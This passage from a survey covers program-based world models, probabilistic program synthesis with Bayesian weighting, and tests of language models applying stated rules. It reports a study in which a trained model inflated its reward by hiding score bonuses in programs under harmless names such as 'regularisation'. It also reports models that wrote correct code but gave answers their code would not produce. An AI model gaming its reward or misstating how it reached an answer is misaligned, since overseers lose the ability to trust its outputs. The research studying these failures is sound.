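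No fixed values of *a* to *d* suit every position, because the same turn of the shoulder moves the fingertip up when the arm points right and down when it points left. This is probably why a single free-point program's response to actions shrank almost to zero when Bai and Xiong fitted it to recordings of many positions. The fitted program predicted that the fingertip would hardly move, which is nearly correct over one short step.

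These programs are all faithful, meaning that the code is the complete reason for its predictions. The two lines above fully account for the impossible prediction of 0.45 metres, and a reader can see the error without new data because the lines use neither the joint angles nor the length of the links. A neural network could learn the same mistake from the same recordings, but a reader would not find it by reading the network's weights.

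The planner sometimes did worse with a false theory than with none. It reached the target in 16.4% of trials with a program that predicts that nothing ever changes. With the 17 programs, it reached the target in between 12.8% and 49.6% of trials, and six of the free-point programs did worse than the no-change program. Bai and Xiong rebuilt the six methods for recorded data and had to leave out parts such as online exploration, so these results are not a fair test of the methods as originally designed.

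Their own method separates the form of a law from its constants. The language model writes six programs that must differ in kind, for instance in which variables an action affects. An optimizer then fits each program's constants to the recordings, and the system keeps the program that predicts five steps ahead with the smallest error on recordings not used for fitting. With Qwen3.5 as the language model, every run selected the law with sines and cosines. The language model first guessed 1 for the link lengths, and the optimizer brought them to within 3% of 0.12. The planner's success rate in the main run was 83.6%.

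With Qwen3-Coder, the correct law was never among the six candidates, and success stayed at 16.4%. Bai and Xiong had the model list 24 general mechanisms from mechanics and robotics before giving it any task, and they added this list to the prompt. The model then proposed jointed arms, and success rose to 84.4%.

### Programs that fit equally well

Two runs found the right law for the fingertip, with nearly identical constants, but only one program stopped the elbow at 2.77 radians, close to the simulator's limit of 2.79. The recordings rarely come near this limit, so the two programs had almost the same error on held-out data. The planner did come near it, because it searches for any movement that works according to the program. With the program that had no limit, it planned movements to angles the arm cannot reach. When Bai and Xiong added the limit to that program, its success rate rose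 to that of the true simulator. Removing the limit from the other program lowered its success rate to 82.8%.

In another task, a point must move from one room to another through a door. Only 21 of the 892 recorded transitions touch the wall between the rooms. Bai and Xiong tested 48 candidate programs by pushing the point into the wall, and 43 let it pass through. With the programs their method selected, the planner still reached its goal in about 94% of trials. The task seldom required predicting where walls are, which would need a better theory.

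Errors can also compensate for each other. In a task about pushing a T-shaped block, some programs had the wrong law for the pusher, and fitting compensated by distorting other constants. In one run the friction came out at −0.13, and the mass of the block fell as low as 0.0003. The planner succeeded in 80% of trials on average with these programs. When the researchers corrected only the pusher, success dropped to 52%, because the remaining errors were no longer offset. A reader who knows that friction can't be negative would distrust such a program, but couldn't tell from the number which line was wrong.

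The obvious remedy is to run an experiment for which the candidates predict different results, such as waiting for day 21 in the case of the bell. Bai and Xiong tried this with five short experiments per choice. In 9 of 24 comparisons, the experiments led to the same program as the recordings had. In the other 15, planning got better six times, got worse six times and stayed the same three times, so five experiments were too few to be useful. Another option is to keep several hypotheses and weight them by their probability, as *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) does.

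### Programs that track hidden state

The arm's state is fully visible, but in many environments the current observation leaves out facts that matter later. A description of a kitchen may mention a closed drawer without listing its contents. In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) look for programs that handle such cases in text environments, using only recorded observations and actions.

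Some programs maintain a belief, a set of variables that store the program's current assumptions, such as what containers hold or which words are still possible in a game of Wordle. One function updates the belief after an action, another uses it to predict the observation, and a third corrects it when the real observation arrives. A user can print the variables at any step and compare them with what happened.

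Many programs can replay the recordings perfectly, including a table that stores every past situation with its outcome. Bai and colleagues guard against such tables in two ways. The examples in the prompt show each type of action both succeeding and failing, so the program has to include the conditions under which the action works. The system also accepts a repair only if it reduces errors on separate recordings. Each request for a repair includes up to 16 failures, with crashes ahead of mistakes in wording.

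In tests across seven environments, a language model suggested actions, the program predicted the result of each, and the language model chose one. The average success rate was 76.4%, compared with 75.7% when a language model also made the predictions and 74.4% for an agent that did not look ahead. These differences are too small to mean much. All the scores in the Maze environment are multiples of one sixth, which suggests very few test games. If there were only six, one more win would raise the overall average by 2.4 points. The reduction in token use is clearer, since the language model used about 64,000 tokens per task on predictions and the program used none.

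Looking ahead with poor programs from the researchers' version of WorldCoder lowered the agent's success rate to 64.4%, ten percentage points lower than without looking ahead.

Matching the observations more closely didn't always help. When Bai and colleagues added a table of memorized training observations to their programs, the predicted text's overlap score with the real text rose from 0.57 to 0.69, but the success rate fell from 76.4% to 72.9%. The table improved details such as object names, but choosing between two actions depends on how their results differ.

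### Better predictions in an Atari game

Dong and colleagues built the Mind-Studio system for Atari games such as Montezuma's Revenge, a maze with ladders, ropes and moving skulls. They select recorded transitions in which something informative happens, such as a collision, and give them to a language model with a "skill file" that lists the object types, the legal actions and the fixed layout of the scene. The model writes complete candidate programs for the game, and the system keeps the one that predicts best on held-back recordings. The researchers also tried rounds of repair but dropped them because the gains were inconsistent.

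On Montezuma's Revenge, Mind-Studio's program predicted the player's position to the pixel, eight frames after the planner's chosen action, on 48.7% of turns, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World's program. Each program guided its own game, so the two figures come from different situations. When both predicted from the same random states, Mind-Studio's program scored 16% and PoE-World's 5%. Part of Mind-Studio's accuracy comes from the skill file. Without it, single-step accuracy fell from 46% to 24% with the same language model.

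The better predictions did not lead to better play. The planner behind the 48.7% figure reached five of eight subgoals whether the predictions came from Mind-Studio, PoE-World or a language model. Dong and colleagues also compared pairs of prediction sources across four games and five planners. The more accurate source did better in 16 of the 56 pairs, tied in 28 and did worse in 12.

An average score can also hide which predictions are right. The language model was correct 99% of the time when the player stood still, but never when the player moved left or right. Mind-Studio's program predicted nearly half of those moves correctly.

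### Coding agents on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 successor to the ARC puzzles, consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. An agent has to discover the rules and the goal by playing, and its score depends on how many actions it needs compared with a person.

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) had a coding agent write a Python model of each game while playing it. A checking program replays every recorded action through the model, which must reproduce the recorded screens exactly. Another tool runs a plan in the model and the real game together and stops at the first difference. The agent also has to simplify its code regularly, replacing special cases with general rules, because a simpler program is more likely to work on later levels. With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games. Rodionov suspects that in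 some of the others, the agent settled on a wrong model too early and kept refining it instead of looking for another.

Two months later, Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested which of these parts mattered. One version of the agent kept only a written description of the game. The others added a program, then regular simplification, then the replay check. The scores, averaged over the 25 games, have a maximum of 100:

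| Model and reasoning effort | Description only | With program | With simplification | With replay check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring the agent to maintain a program did not reliably help on its own, and with GPT-5.5 it lowered the score. The full version scored highest every time, though sometimes by less than a point, and it used about two to three times as many tokens as the description-only version. All four versions could write and run short scripts, so the experiment measures the value of keeping a theory of the game in code, not of code in general. Each agent played each game only once, and results on a single game varied a lot.

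With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the description-only version and the full version both completed all 183 levels, scoring 96.0 and 98.8 respectively. The games were public before that model was released, so its training data may have included some of them.

Rodionov states that passing the replay check establishes consistency with the transitions seen so far, not correctness in new situations. A perfect score on the bell record has the same limit. Faithfulness is also limited here, because the program's predictions come from its code, but nothing forces the agent to follow them when it chooses a move. The code therefore explains what the program predicted but may not explain the agent's move.

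### Code that runs and worlds that work

Recorded transitions can at least be used to rule out some false programs. *ExeWorldBench* (Peng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studies what language models build without recorded transitions. Each task provides a picture of a machine or a written specification, and the model writes a program that builds the machine in the 3D software Blender and sets it in motion. The researchers record whether the code runs. Separately, another language model, Claude Opus 5.5, looks at frames from the result and rates from 0 to 10 whether each stage behaves properly and sets off the next.

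The share of programs that run can be high even when their average rating for cause and effect is low. In one set of tasks, the machines are chains of 4 to 13 stages made of parts such as ramps, dominoes and seesaws. After GPT-6 Astra had repaired technical errors in the code, 79% of Kimi K3's programs ran, but their average rating was 0.00. For Claude Fable 5.1, 93% ran and the rating was 1.84. When Fable 5.1 worked as a coding agent, all its programs ran and the rating rose to 4.08. GPT-6 Astra, working as a coding agent, got the highest rating, 5.25, and 99% of its programs ran. However, the same agent had assembled the reference animations for these tasks, which may have given it an advantage.

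Ratings generally fell as the chains grew longer. In tasks that described a goal in words, models without an agent's tools usually set up the starting scene better than they produced the required events and final state.

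## Probabilistic programs and predictions averaged over many theories

When several programs fit the same record, a system can keep them all, weight each by its probability, and average their predictions. To do this, it needs theories that allow for chance. A single unexpected silence refutes `return day % 7 == 0`, but it only lowers the weight of a theory that gives the bell a 90% chance of ringing.

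A probabilistic program makes random choices as it runs, so each run gives one possible outcome and many runs together give a distribution over outcomes. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) calls probabilistic programming languages a natural choice for AI systems that do science, because a system can use the same code to infer hidden causes from noisy data, compare theories and simulate interventions. Church, an early language of this kind, appeared in 2008.

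### Random choices, conditions and a query

This program, written in an invented notation, concerns a lamp that does not always light when someone presses its switch:

```
p = choose(0.9 with probability 0.2, 0.5 with probability 0.8)
for result in [light, light, dark, light]:
    observe(press(p) == result)
return press(p)
```

`press(p)` returns "light" with probability `p` and "dark" otherwise. The first line chooses randomly between two theories of the lamp. The `observe` line conditions on the data by counting only the runs whose simulated presses match the four recorded results. The last line is the query, in this case the result of the next press.

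The simplest way to get the answer is to run the program many times and throw away the runs that don't match all four results. Out of a million runs, about 65,000 match, and about 59% of those return "light", so the program's prediction is a 59% chance of a light.

### Weighing programs by length and fit

The 0.2 and 0.8 in the first line are prior probabilities, the weights of the theories before any data. One common rule halves a program's prior weight for each extra bit of length. If ℓ(*h*) is the length of program *h* in bits and *D* is the data, Bayes' rule then gives the posterior probability

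*P*(*h* | *D*) = 2^(−ℓ(*h*)) · *P*(*D* | *h*) / *Z*

where *P*(*D* | *h*) is the probability that *h* gives to the data, and *Z* is the sum of 2^(−ℓ(*h*)) · *P*(*D* | *h*) over all the programs, so that the posteriors add up to 1. If a program contains unknown quantities, such as a growth rate, *P*(*D* | *h*) is an average over their possible values, which statisticians call the marginal likelihood.

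The prediction for a new input *x* is the posterior predictive:

*P*(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Σ *P*(*h* | *D*) · *P*(*y* | *x*, *h*)

The average covers all the programs and weights each one's prediction by its posterior probability. The Scientist AI proposed in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* would train its inference network to approximate this average.

The length prior can rank theories that fit equally well, such as `day % 7 == 0` and `day in (7, 14)` in the bell example. The first expression is two characters shorter, and at eight bits per character that makes it 2¹⁶, or 65,536, times as probable. This advantage depends on the encoding, and a language with a short built-in command for lists of days could reverse it.

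### Two theories of a lamp

Theory A gives the lamp a 0.9 chance of lighting on each press, and theory B gives it a 0.5 chance. Theory A is two bits longer, so its prior weight is a quarter of B's, which makes the priors 0.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The table shows how two possible records change these weights. Each record is a specific sequence of results, so its probability isn't multiplied by the number of possible orderings.

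| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Probability of 3 lights in 4 trials | 0.0729 | 0.0625 |
| Posterior after 4 trials | 0.226 | 0.774 |
| Probability of 9 lights in 10 trials | 0.0387 | 0.00098 |
| Posterior after 10 trials | 0.908 | 0.092 |

After four trials, the predicted chance of a light is 0.226 × 0.9 + 0.774 × 0.5 = 0.590. After ten trials, it is 0.908 × 0.9 + 0.092 × 0.5 = 0.863. The prior matters less as data accumulate. If a different language made the two theories equally long, the prediction after four trials would rise from 0.590 to 0.715, but the prediction after ten would rise only from 0.863 to 0.890.

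Neither theory alone predicts 0.590, so a faithful explanation of that prediction has to include both theories and their weights. Theory B has the larger weight after four trials, but a system that gave only B as its reason would misdescribe its prediction, because B alone predicts 0.5. If someone changes the 0.9 in theory A to 0.7 without changing the theory's length, the prediction drops to 0.558, even though the stated reason, theory B, is unchanged.

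A real set may contain hundreds of programs, more than most people will read. A system can list only some of them if it also reports the total posterior weight of the rest. If that weight is *ε*, averaging over only the listed theories changes the predicted probability by at most *ε*. For example, leaving out theory A after four trials omits 0.226 of the weight and shifts the prediction by 0.09. The system can instead predict from the leading theory alone. A single program is then again a faithful explanation of the prediction, but that prediction is 0.5 and ignores the evidence for A.

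### How a system computes the average

With two theories, the system can evaluate both. This method, called enumeration, gives the exact answer if the set of theories is finite and each program's probabilities can be computed. But there can be up to 2*ⁿ* programs of *n* bits, so enumeration becomes impractical as programs get longer. Da Costa (2024), in *Toward Universal and Interpretable World Models for Open-ended Learning Agents*, notes that the set of candidate programs is extremely large even for simplified Atari games.

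Throwing away runs that don't match the record fails for a similar reason. If the light came on in 90 of 100 trials, fewer than one run in 100 trillion would reproduce the record. Practical systems therefore use methods that concentrate on programs that fit it.

Markov chain Monte Carlo moves between programs by proposing a small random change to the current program at each step, then accepting or rejecting it. If it is equally likely to propose a move between two programs in either direction, it always accepts a move to a more probable program. It accepts a move to a less probable one with probability equal to the new program's posterior divided by the current program's. In the lamp example after four trials, it always accepts a move from A to B but accepts a move from B to A only 29% of the time. In the long run it therefore spends 22.6% of its steps at A, which is A's posterior. The method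 needs only the ratio of two posteriors, so it never computes the sum *Z*. However, it may stay near one program for a very long time if every path to a better one goes through programs that fit badly.

Sequential Monte Carlo keeps a population of programs, called particles, and takes in the data or improves the programs in stages. At each stage it weights the particles by how well they fit, copies those with high weights, drops many with low weights, and may then vary the copies. Suppose two particles represent lamp theory A, eight represent B, and the first press gives dark. A's share of the weight falls to 4.8%. If the method now draws ten new particles independently, there is a 61% chance that none is A. In that case, the prediction will stay at 0.5 unless a later step proposes A again, even if the next nine presses all give a light, which would make the exact answer 0.863.

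Even when nothing goes wrong, a finite sample has random error. If a system estimates the 0.590 from 100 independent matching runs, the standard error is about 0.05, so results of 0.54 or 0.64 would be unsurprising. With 10,000 runs, the standard error is about 0.005.

### When no algorithm can condition

Ackerman, Freer and Roy (2010) prove in *On the Computability of Conditional Probability* that some programs define distributions that a computer can sample from but whose conditional distributions no computer can calculate, however long it runs.

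The lamp's results are discrete, so conditioning on them only requires dividing one probability by another. If the data were an exact brightness, a real number with infinitely many digits, every possible value would have probability zero and the division would be 0/0. Mathematicians have another definition of the conditional distribution for such cases, but it provides no general way to calculate it. Ackerman and colleagues construct two random quantities between 0 and 1 that a program can generate to any accuracy. Computing the distribution of the first given the second would solve the halting problem, which asks whether an arbitrary program ever stops and which no algorithm can solve. Therefore no inference algorithm, however slow, can work for every program.

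They also show that, subject to technical conditions, conditioning is computable in many ordinary cases, including discrete data and models with a computable conditional density. It is also computable when measurements contain independent noise with a bounded, computable density, as many scientific models assume. Even when conditioning is computable, it may be slow. Cryptographers rely on functions that are easy to run forwards but believed to be infeasible to reverse, and conditioning a random input on such a function's output would amount to reversing it.

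### What the explanation has to include

The formula *y* = *I*(*h*)(*x*, *r*) still applies to these predictions, but *h* now includes all the theories, their priors and the data, and the interpreter *I* includes the inference algorithm and its settings. Anyone given all of this and the seed *r* can rerun the calculation and get the same number.

That number may still be far from the value implied by the theories and data. In the run that lost theory A, the reported 0.5 follows exactly from the algorithm and its seed, but a reader who saw only the theories and the ten results would calculate 0.863. A sampled prediction therefore depends on both the program and the inference algorithm, so its explanation should name the algorithm and estimate its error. Running the algorithm again with other seeds would reveal the problem here, because about four runs in ten would keep A, but it would miss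 an error that every run shares, such as Markov chains that all start near the same poor program and never leave.

### Systems that write and weigh such programs

*Bayesian Synthesis of Probabilistic Programs for Automatic Data Modeling* (Saad, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that infers probabilistic programs from data. For data that change over time, it uses a small language with five basic patterns, including linear trends, periodic cycles and noise. A program can add patterns, multiply them or switch from one to another at a change point. The prior comes from a grammar that generates programs at random. A Markov chain then replaces parts of a program and accepts or rejects each change. Saad and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, the chain's distribution approaches the exact posterior as the number of steps grows.

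They applied the system to airline passenger numbers from 1948 to 1960 and drew 60 programs. Of these, 95% contained a linear trend, 95% a periodic cycle and 22% a change point. Each pattern has its own symbol in the code, so a short script can count them and readers can understand the whole set without reading every program. Even if the 60 were independent draws from the exact posterior, the 22% would have a standard error of about five percentage points.

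Language models have removed the need for such a small language. In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) use a language model to translate sentences into a probabilistic program. General knowledge becomes definitions. An observation, such as one player beating another in a tug-of-war tournament, becomes a condition, and a question, such as who will win the next match, becomes a query. An inference algorithm then calculates the answer. The paper's worked examples are small and illustrative, so they provide little evidence about how often the translations are right.

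*Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models* (Li, Fox and Goodman, 2024) describes a system that searches for programs that fit real data. A language model writes several probabilistic programs, and Markov chain Monte Carlo fits their unknown quantities. Each program's score measures how well it predicts each data point after fitting the others. A second language model reads the best programs, their scores and their predictions, then writes criticism for the next round. The researchers tested the system on four datasets, each in three versions: the original, a simulated copy, and a simulated copy without a description of what the numbers meant. On 9 of these 12 versions, the system's program performed about as well as one written by an expert.

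Knowledge of the subject could mislead the system. For counts of peregrine falcons in the French Jura, the language model chose logistic growth, a standard law for populations, which cannot reproduce the initial decline in the data. Its program scored −173.1, against −142.2 for the expert's (higher is better). On the simulated copy without descriptions, the model chose a polynomial and came close to the expert, with −136.4 against −130.5. The system looks for one best program and averages only over the unknown quantities inside it, so that program and the posterior distribution of those quantities are enough to explain a prediction.

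*Large Language Bayes* (Domke, 2025) averages over the programs themselves. A language model writes many programs from the same description of a problem, and the system weights each in proportion to an estimate of its marginal likelihood. The prior is the probability that the language model would write a given program. People can't inspect this prior as they could a rule based on program length, and the system never calculates it. It takes effect through sampling, because programs the model is more likely to write appear more often in the sample.

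In one test, the description came with a 22-day record of rain, including rain on the last three days, and the question was whether it would rain the next day. Of the 1,024 programs that Llama 3.3 70B wrote, 960 ran. Many of them treated the days as independent and predicted roughly the overall rate of rain, 0.364. A plain average of all the programs gave 0.573. The weighted average was 0.793, and almost all of it came from one program that took several previous days into account. The system could identify that program only after fitting and weighting the others.

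The weighted average looked clearly better than the plain average on a problem about the gold content of a rod, at least with 150 measurements, but not on problems about polls and city temperatures. On the gold problem, only 71 of 16,384 programs ran with the larger dataset, and one of them received almost all the weight. This is risky because, according to Domke's analysis, the number of programs needed for a given accuracy grows with the distance between the prior and the posterior. If a language model rarely writes the kind of program that fits best, even a large sample may miss it.

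*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) uses sequential Monte Carlo in a system called ModelSMC. Its particles are simulators written in code, and a language model revises them between rounds. To test the system on kidney physiology, the researchers removed the part of an existing simulator that controls the hormone aldosterone. The data were measurements at five times under each of four diets. In every run, the programs with high weights restored a feedback mechanism similar to the original simulator's.

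ModelSMC also searched for improvements to a standard model of a nerve cell, using ten real recordings. Ten runs produced 1,445 weighted programs, which a language model sorted by the type of ion channel they added. A slow potassium current ranked first in nine of the ten runs. Such a ranking shows which idea the programs have in common, even though their code differs.

However, keeping a population did not lead to better individual programs. Wahl and colleagues compared the full method with a version that repeatedly revises a single program. On all three tasks, the single-program version's best program fitted the data better in the median run. Its negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 243.3 against the full method's 256.0 for the nerve cell, and 36.5 against 42.9 for the kidney. The population adds information about the alternatives. Wahl and colleagues prove that the weights converge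 to the exact posterior as the number of particles grows, but the proof assumes exact likelihoods and proposals that match the prior. The real system has neither, and a run on the nerve cell generates only about 150 new programs.

*Model Discovery Agent* (Murphy, 2026) also chooses which experiment to run. Its language model only proposes theories. Other algorithms estimate the theories' weights, and the system then selects an experiment for which the theories make different predictions. It can predict from the average over theories or from the most probable theory alone. It can also lower a theory's prior for each free parameter the theory has, but it doesn't by default.

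In one benchmark, the task is to find the laws of simulated chemical reactions, and an error of 0.05 or less counts as a pass. After 15 experiments, Murphy's system had found the correct formula for a simple enzyme reaction, with an error of 0.002. For a reaction that also depended on temperature and an inhibitor, it found the true law with some unnecessary extra factors and had an error of 0.033. A rival system's formula for that reaction raised the temperature to the power 25.8 and had an error of 0.750. The rival did better on a third reaction, with an error of 0.018 against 0.115, because Murphy's system chose a formula that levels off at high concentrations, while the true law does not.

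### Weights that depend on more than theory and data

Bayes' rule gives two programs the same marginal likelihood if they define the same distribution, but practical systems may give them different ones. Xu (2026), in *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant*, examined a standard model of how coaching affected test scores in eight schools. The model can be written as two programs that are mathematically the same theory. One draws each school's effect from a bell curve with mean *μ* and spread *τ*. The other draws a number *z* from a standard bell curve and sets the effect to *μ* + *τz*.

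Domke's method cannot calculate the marginal likelihood exactly, so it uses a lower bound. The gap between the bound and the true value depends on how the program is written. With a simple bound, the second version of the school model received 6.1 times the weight of the first. With Domke's bound, the ratio was 1.9, and it rose to 8.9 in a model with 64 groups. The largest ratio in any test was 31.9, again with the simple bound. A 6.1-fold error in the weights against theory B would move the lamp prediction after four trials from 0.590 to 0.756.

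No single style avoids the problem, because the first version got the higher weight for some other models. In 360 programs written by six language models, the share in the first style ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the language model. Xu proposes generating equivalent versions of each program, checking that they are equivalent, and using the highest bound among them.

Different rules for setting the weights can favor different programs. In *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 250 programs for each of three problems about the yearly cost of natural disasters in US counties. In each problem, one program received almost all the Bayesian weight (1.000, 1.000 and 0.998). The researchers then tried stacking, which chooses the weights that give the best predictions of each data point from the others.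 For hurricanes, stacking gave 0.759 to one program, 0.238 to another, and almost nothing to the program that had received all the Bayesian weight. Predictions for ten held-out counties were about equally good with either set of weights, scoring −5.983 with the Bayesian weights and −5.999 with stacking.

Each set of weights faithfully explains its own predictions, but different sets would give a reader different ideas about hurricane losses. A weight of 1.000 therefore means only that a program fits much better than the others in the set, which can happen even if all of them are false.

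Bayes' rule also assumes that the probabilities a program gives to all possible datasets add up to 1. Many probabilistic languages don't enforce this, since they let a program add any number to its own score. Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, trained a small language model to write programs for three yes-or-no results, rewarding it with the logarithm of the probability that each program gave to the data. A program whose probabilities add up to 1 can't score above 0, because none of them can exceed 1. By the fifth step of both training runs, some programs' probabilities for the eight possible outcomes did not add up to 1. Later in training, some programs scored between 7 and 20, and a score of 7 corresponds to a "probability" of about 1,100.

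Most of these programs contained a line that added a bonus to the score, sometimes under a harmless-sounding name such as "regularisation". A reader can see the bonus in the code, but in a weighted average such a program would take weight from honestly scored theories without predicting any better. Karwowski and colleagues define a restricted language in which a program must observe each data point exactly once and cannot add to its score directly, and they prove that probabilities in this language always add up to 1. Of 1,163 models written in the language Stan, 62% met a practical version of these rules, either unchanged or after mechanical edits.

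## When a neural network runs the theory or answers in its place

In the systems covered so far, a neural network often wrote the program, but a fixed algorithm ran it. Some systems give a trained network that second job too, usually because the theory is in ordinary language or would take too long to run. The prediction is then

*y* = *N*(*h*, *x*; *w*)

where *N* is the network and *w* its weights, often billions of numbers. Someone who has only *h* and *x* can no longer work out *y*, because *w* affects it as well. How much of the guarantee survives depends on whether the network has to use the theory each time it answers, and on what else it could use instead.

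### A language model applies a written rule

Suppose a language model reads "the bell rings every seventh day" and has to say whether the bell rings on day 21. It will almost certainly say yes. It may have divided 21 by 7, or it may associate bells with weeks. If we change "seventh" to "fifth", the correct answer becomes no, and a good model will usually change its answer too. The Python version of the rule is certain to change its answer, but we can only find out how often a language model does by running experiments.

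Early experiments went badly. In *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling*, Qiu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 infer rules from examples in four datasets. In ACRE, the model must work out which objects set off a machine. In MiniSCAN, it must find the grammar that connects made-up commands to their translations, given 14 examples. In List Functions, it must find the operation that turns one list of numbers into another. MiniARC consists of ARC puzzles on 5×5 grids.

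GPT-4 proposed and repaired rules in the search loop described earlier, with five candidates per round for up to three rounds. A small program applied the rules for ACRE, and a parser applied the grammars for MiniSCAN. For the other two datasets, GPT-4 translated its rule into Python.

The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the predictions for all new examples were correct. In the middle row, GPT-4 also took the place of the interpreter.

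| Method | ACRE | MiniSCAN | List Functions | MiniARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 answers directly | 28.0 | 0.0 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4 refines rules and interprets them | 32.0 | 0.0 | 52.0 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4 refines rules, a symbolic interpreter runs them | 59.0 | 85.0 | 61.2 | 14.6 |

Qiu and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to apply the rules from the bottom row to new examples. On MiniSCAN, the share of solved tasks fell from above 80% to almost zero. The rules were the same, so the whole loss came from execution. MiniSCAN's rules call one another repeatedly, so an early error carries into later steps, and a task fails if even one example is wrong. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step, or taking a vote over several answers, did not eliminate the loss.

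When GPT-4 answered MiniSCAN directly, it got 61.7% of individual answers right but did not complete any task. It can't have been applying one correct rule throughout, so some of its correct answers must have come from another kind of computation.

On MiniARC, direct answers were right for 33.1% of individual grids, against 18.7% with rules. *Think Through a Bottleneck* (2026) describes a similar loss in translation puzzles, where putting an insight into words drops small but important details. A network can thus be more accurate without its own stated rule, so engineers have a reason to let it answer directly.

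### Newer tests of the gap

Models have since become much better at following short rules. *CWM* (2025) describes a language model trained on records of running programs. On CruxEval, a test in which the model predicts the output of short Python functions, it was right about 94% of the time when it reasoned freely in words and about 88% when it wrote out a predicted execution trace, which was less than half as long. But a reader can check the trace by running the function and finding the first line where the prediction goes wrong.

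*MatheMagic* (2025) tests models on nine altered versions of arithmetic. Most models did better with the rule and no examples than with 512 examples and no rule, which suggests that applying a rule was easier than inferring it. The reverse was true with MiniSCAN, probably because one altered operation takes far fewer steps to apply than a recursive grammar.

Longer computations are more likely to go wrong because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete 42 steps without a mistake about 66% of the time, and 200 steps about 13% of the time. Models can also stop early. *Beyond Factual Knowledge* (2026) gives an example from an invented world, where a big fox owns seven "ashen frosts". Entering a garden makes the fox starve, starving makes it drop three other objects, and it loses two frosts for each object dropped, which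 leaves one frost. The model had all these rules but used only the first and answered seven.

Gasparro and Ciancarini, in *Operability as Structural Grounding*, compared reasoning about code with running it. The model had to find a path through mazes with locked doors, picking up the right key before going through each door. In one condition, the model reasoned in words. In another, it wrote a search program and worked out what path the program would return without running it. In the third, a Python interpreter ran the program and returned the output to the model. They repeated the comparison with job scheduling, where the model wrote conditions for the solver Clingo.

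| Model and task | Reasoning in words | Tracing its own code | Running the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, mazes | 71% | 56% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, mazes | 75% | 60% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scheduling | 23% | 13% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, harder mazes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, harder mazes | 80% | 0% | 100% |

The 97% for scheduling allows up to two corrections after feedback from the solver. The figure for the first attempt was 47%, which is fairer to compare with the 13%. In the original mazes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet often wrote a correct search program and then reported a path that the program would not have produced.

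The two newer models solved nearly all the original mazes in every condition, so Gasparro and Ciancarini made the mazes harder. Gemini 3 Flash still found a valid path every time. The search method in its code always returns a shortest path, but when the model traced the code itself, its paths were on average 4% longer. In one maze it reported 52 steps where the program would have returned 42. Its path crossed the third key's square at step 14, which would have picked up the key in the program, but later went back five steps to fetch it. The model's reasoning text shows that it split the maze into phases and solved each by rough judgement, separately from the code.

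As in the second bell system, the program shown is correct, but another process produces the answer. Measuring accuracy could not reveal this, because every path was valid. Checking path length reveals only some cases, because a maze can have several shortest paths and a model that finds one by its own method would pass. The true rate of such answers may therefore be higher than the 4% average.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0% for a different reason. In all ten trials it reached its 32,000-token limit before answering, which is less misleading than giving an answer with the wrong explanation. When the researchers let one trial continue past the limit, the model produced about 127,000 tokens of distances and possible routes but never wrote the program it had announced.

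Gasparro and Ciancarini conclude that no amount of internal reasoning can replace execution. Their evidence is too limited to support this, because they ran only ten trials per condition for each newer model and tested none of the strongest models of late 2026. The programs that models can trace reliably have clearly grown longer. But even if a model traced every test program correctly, its answers would still depend on its weights, and a user could only trust the next trace on the basis of the model's past record.

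A model's ability to state a rule can also differ from its ability to act on it. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) measures how well models state the hidden rules of text games and how efficiently they play. Across 48 combinations of model and task, the rank correlation between the two was 0.54, compared with 0.85 for people. Some models may have succeeded by recalling similar examples instead of using a rule. Even a high correlation would not show that the stated rule produced any particular move.

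Engineers can preserve part of the guarantee by limiting the interpreting network's input. In Qiu and colleagues' design, the interpreter has no access to the examples behind a rule. *Think Through a Bottleneck* likewise gives the finished rule to a separate language model, called the Inferer, which applies it to new inputs. The examples can then affect the answer only through the text of the rule, but the Inferer's weights can affect it too. If the Inferer has already learned the language in a translation puzzle, it can translate correctly regardless of the rule.

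### An interpreter that learns its language

Python rejects any text that breaks its grammar, and nobody can give one of its symbols a new meaning without defining it first. Norelli (2023), in *Artificial Scientific Discovery*, argues that this is too rigid for science, because scientists change their language as they find new things to explain. His alternative, Explanatory Learning, starts without an interpreter. The system has to learn what symbols mean only from sequences of them paired with observations of the phenomena they explain. Norelli tested this on a version of Zendo, a game in which players try to discover a secret rule about arrangements of pieces.

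A learned interpreter also returns an answer when a hypothesis lacks a bracket or uses a word in a slightly new way, whereas a fixed interpreter stops with an error. A system can therefore test a nearly correct hypothesis instead of throwing it away. But the system loses the error message, which many of the translation pipelines used to detect a bad program. A learned interpreter returns a prediction even for a hypothesis that has no definite meaning, and most of that prediction must then come from the network's weights.

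Language models of the time could not learn to interpret an unfamiliar language. Norelli and his colleagues built a Zendo-style benchmark of explanations, and the models did no better than chance on it, while people solved it completely.

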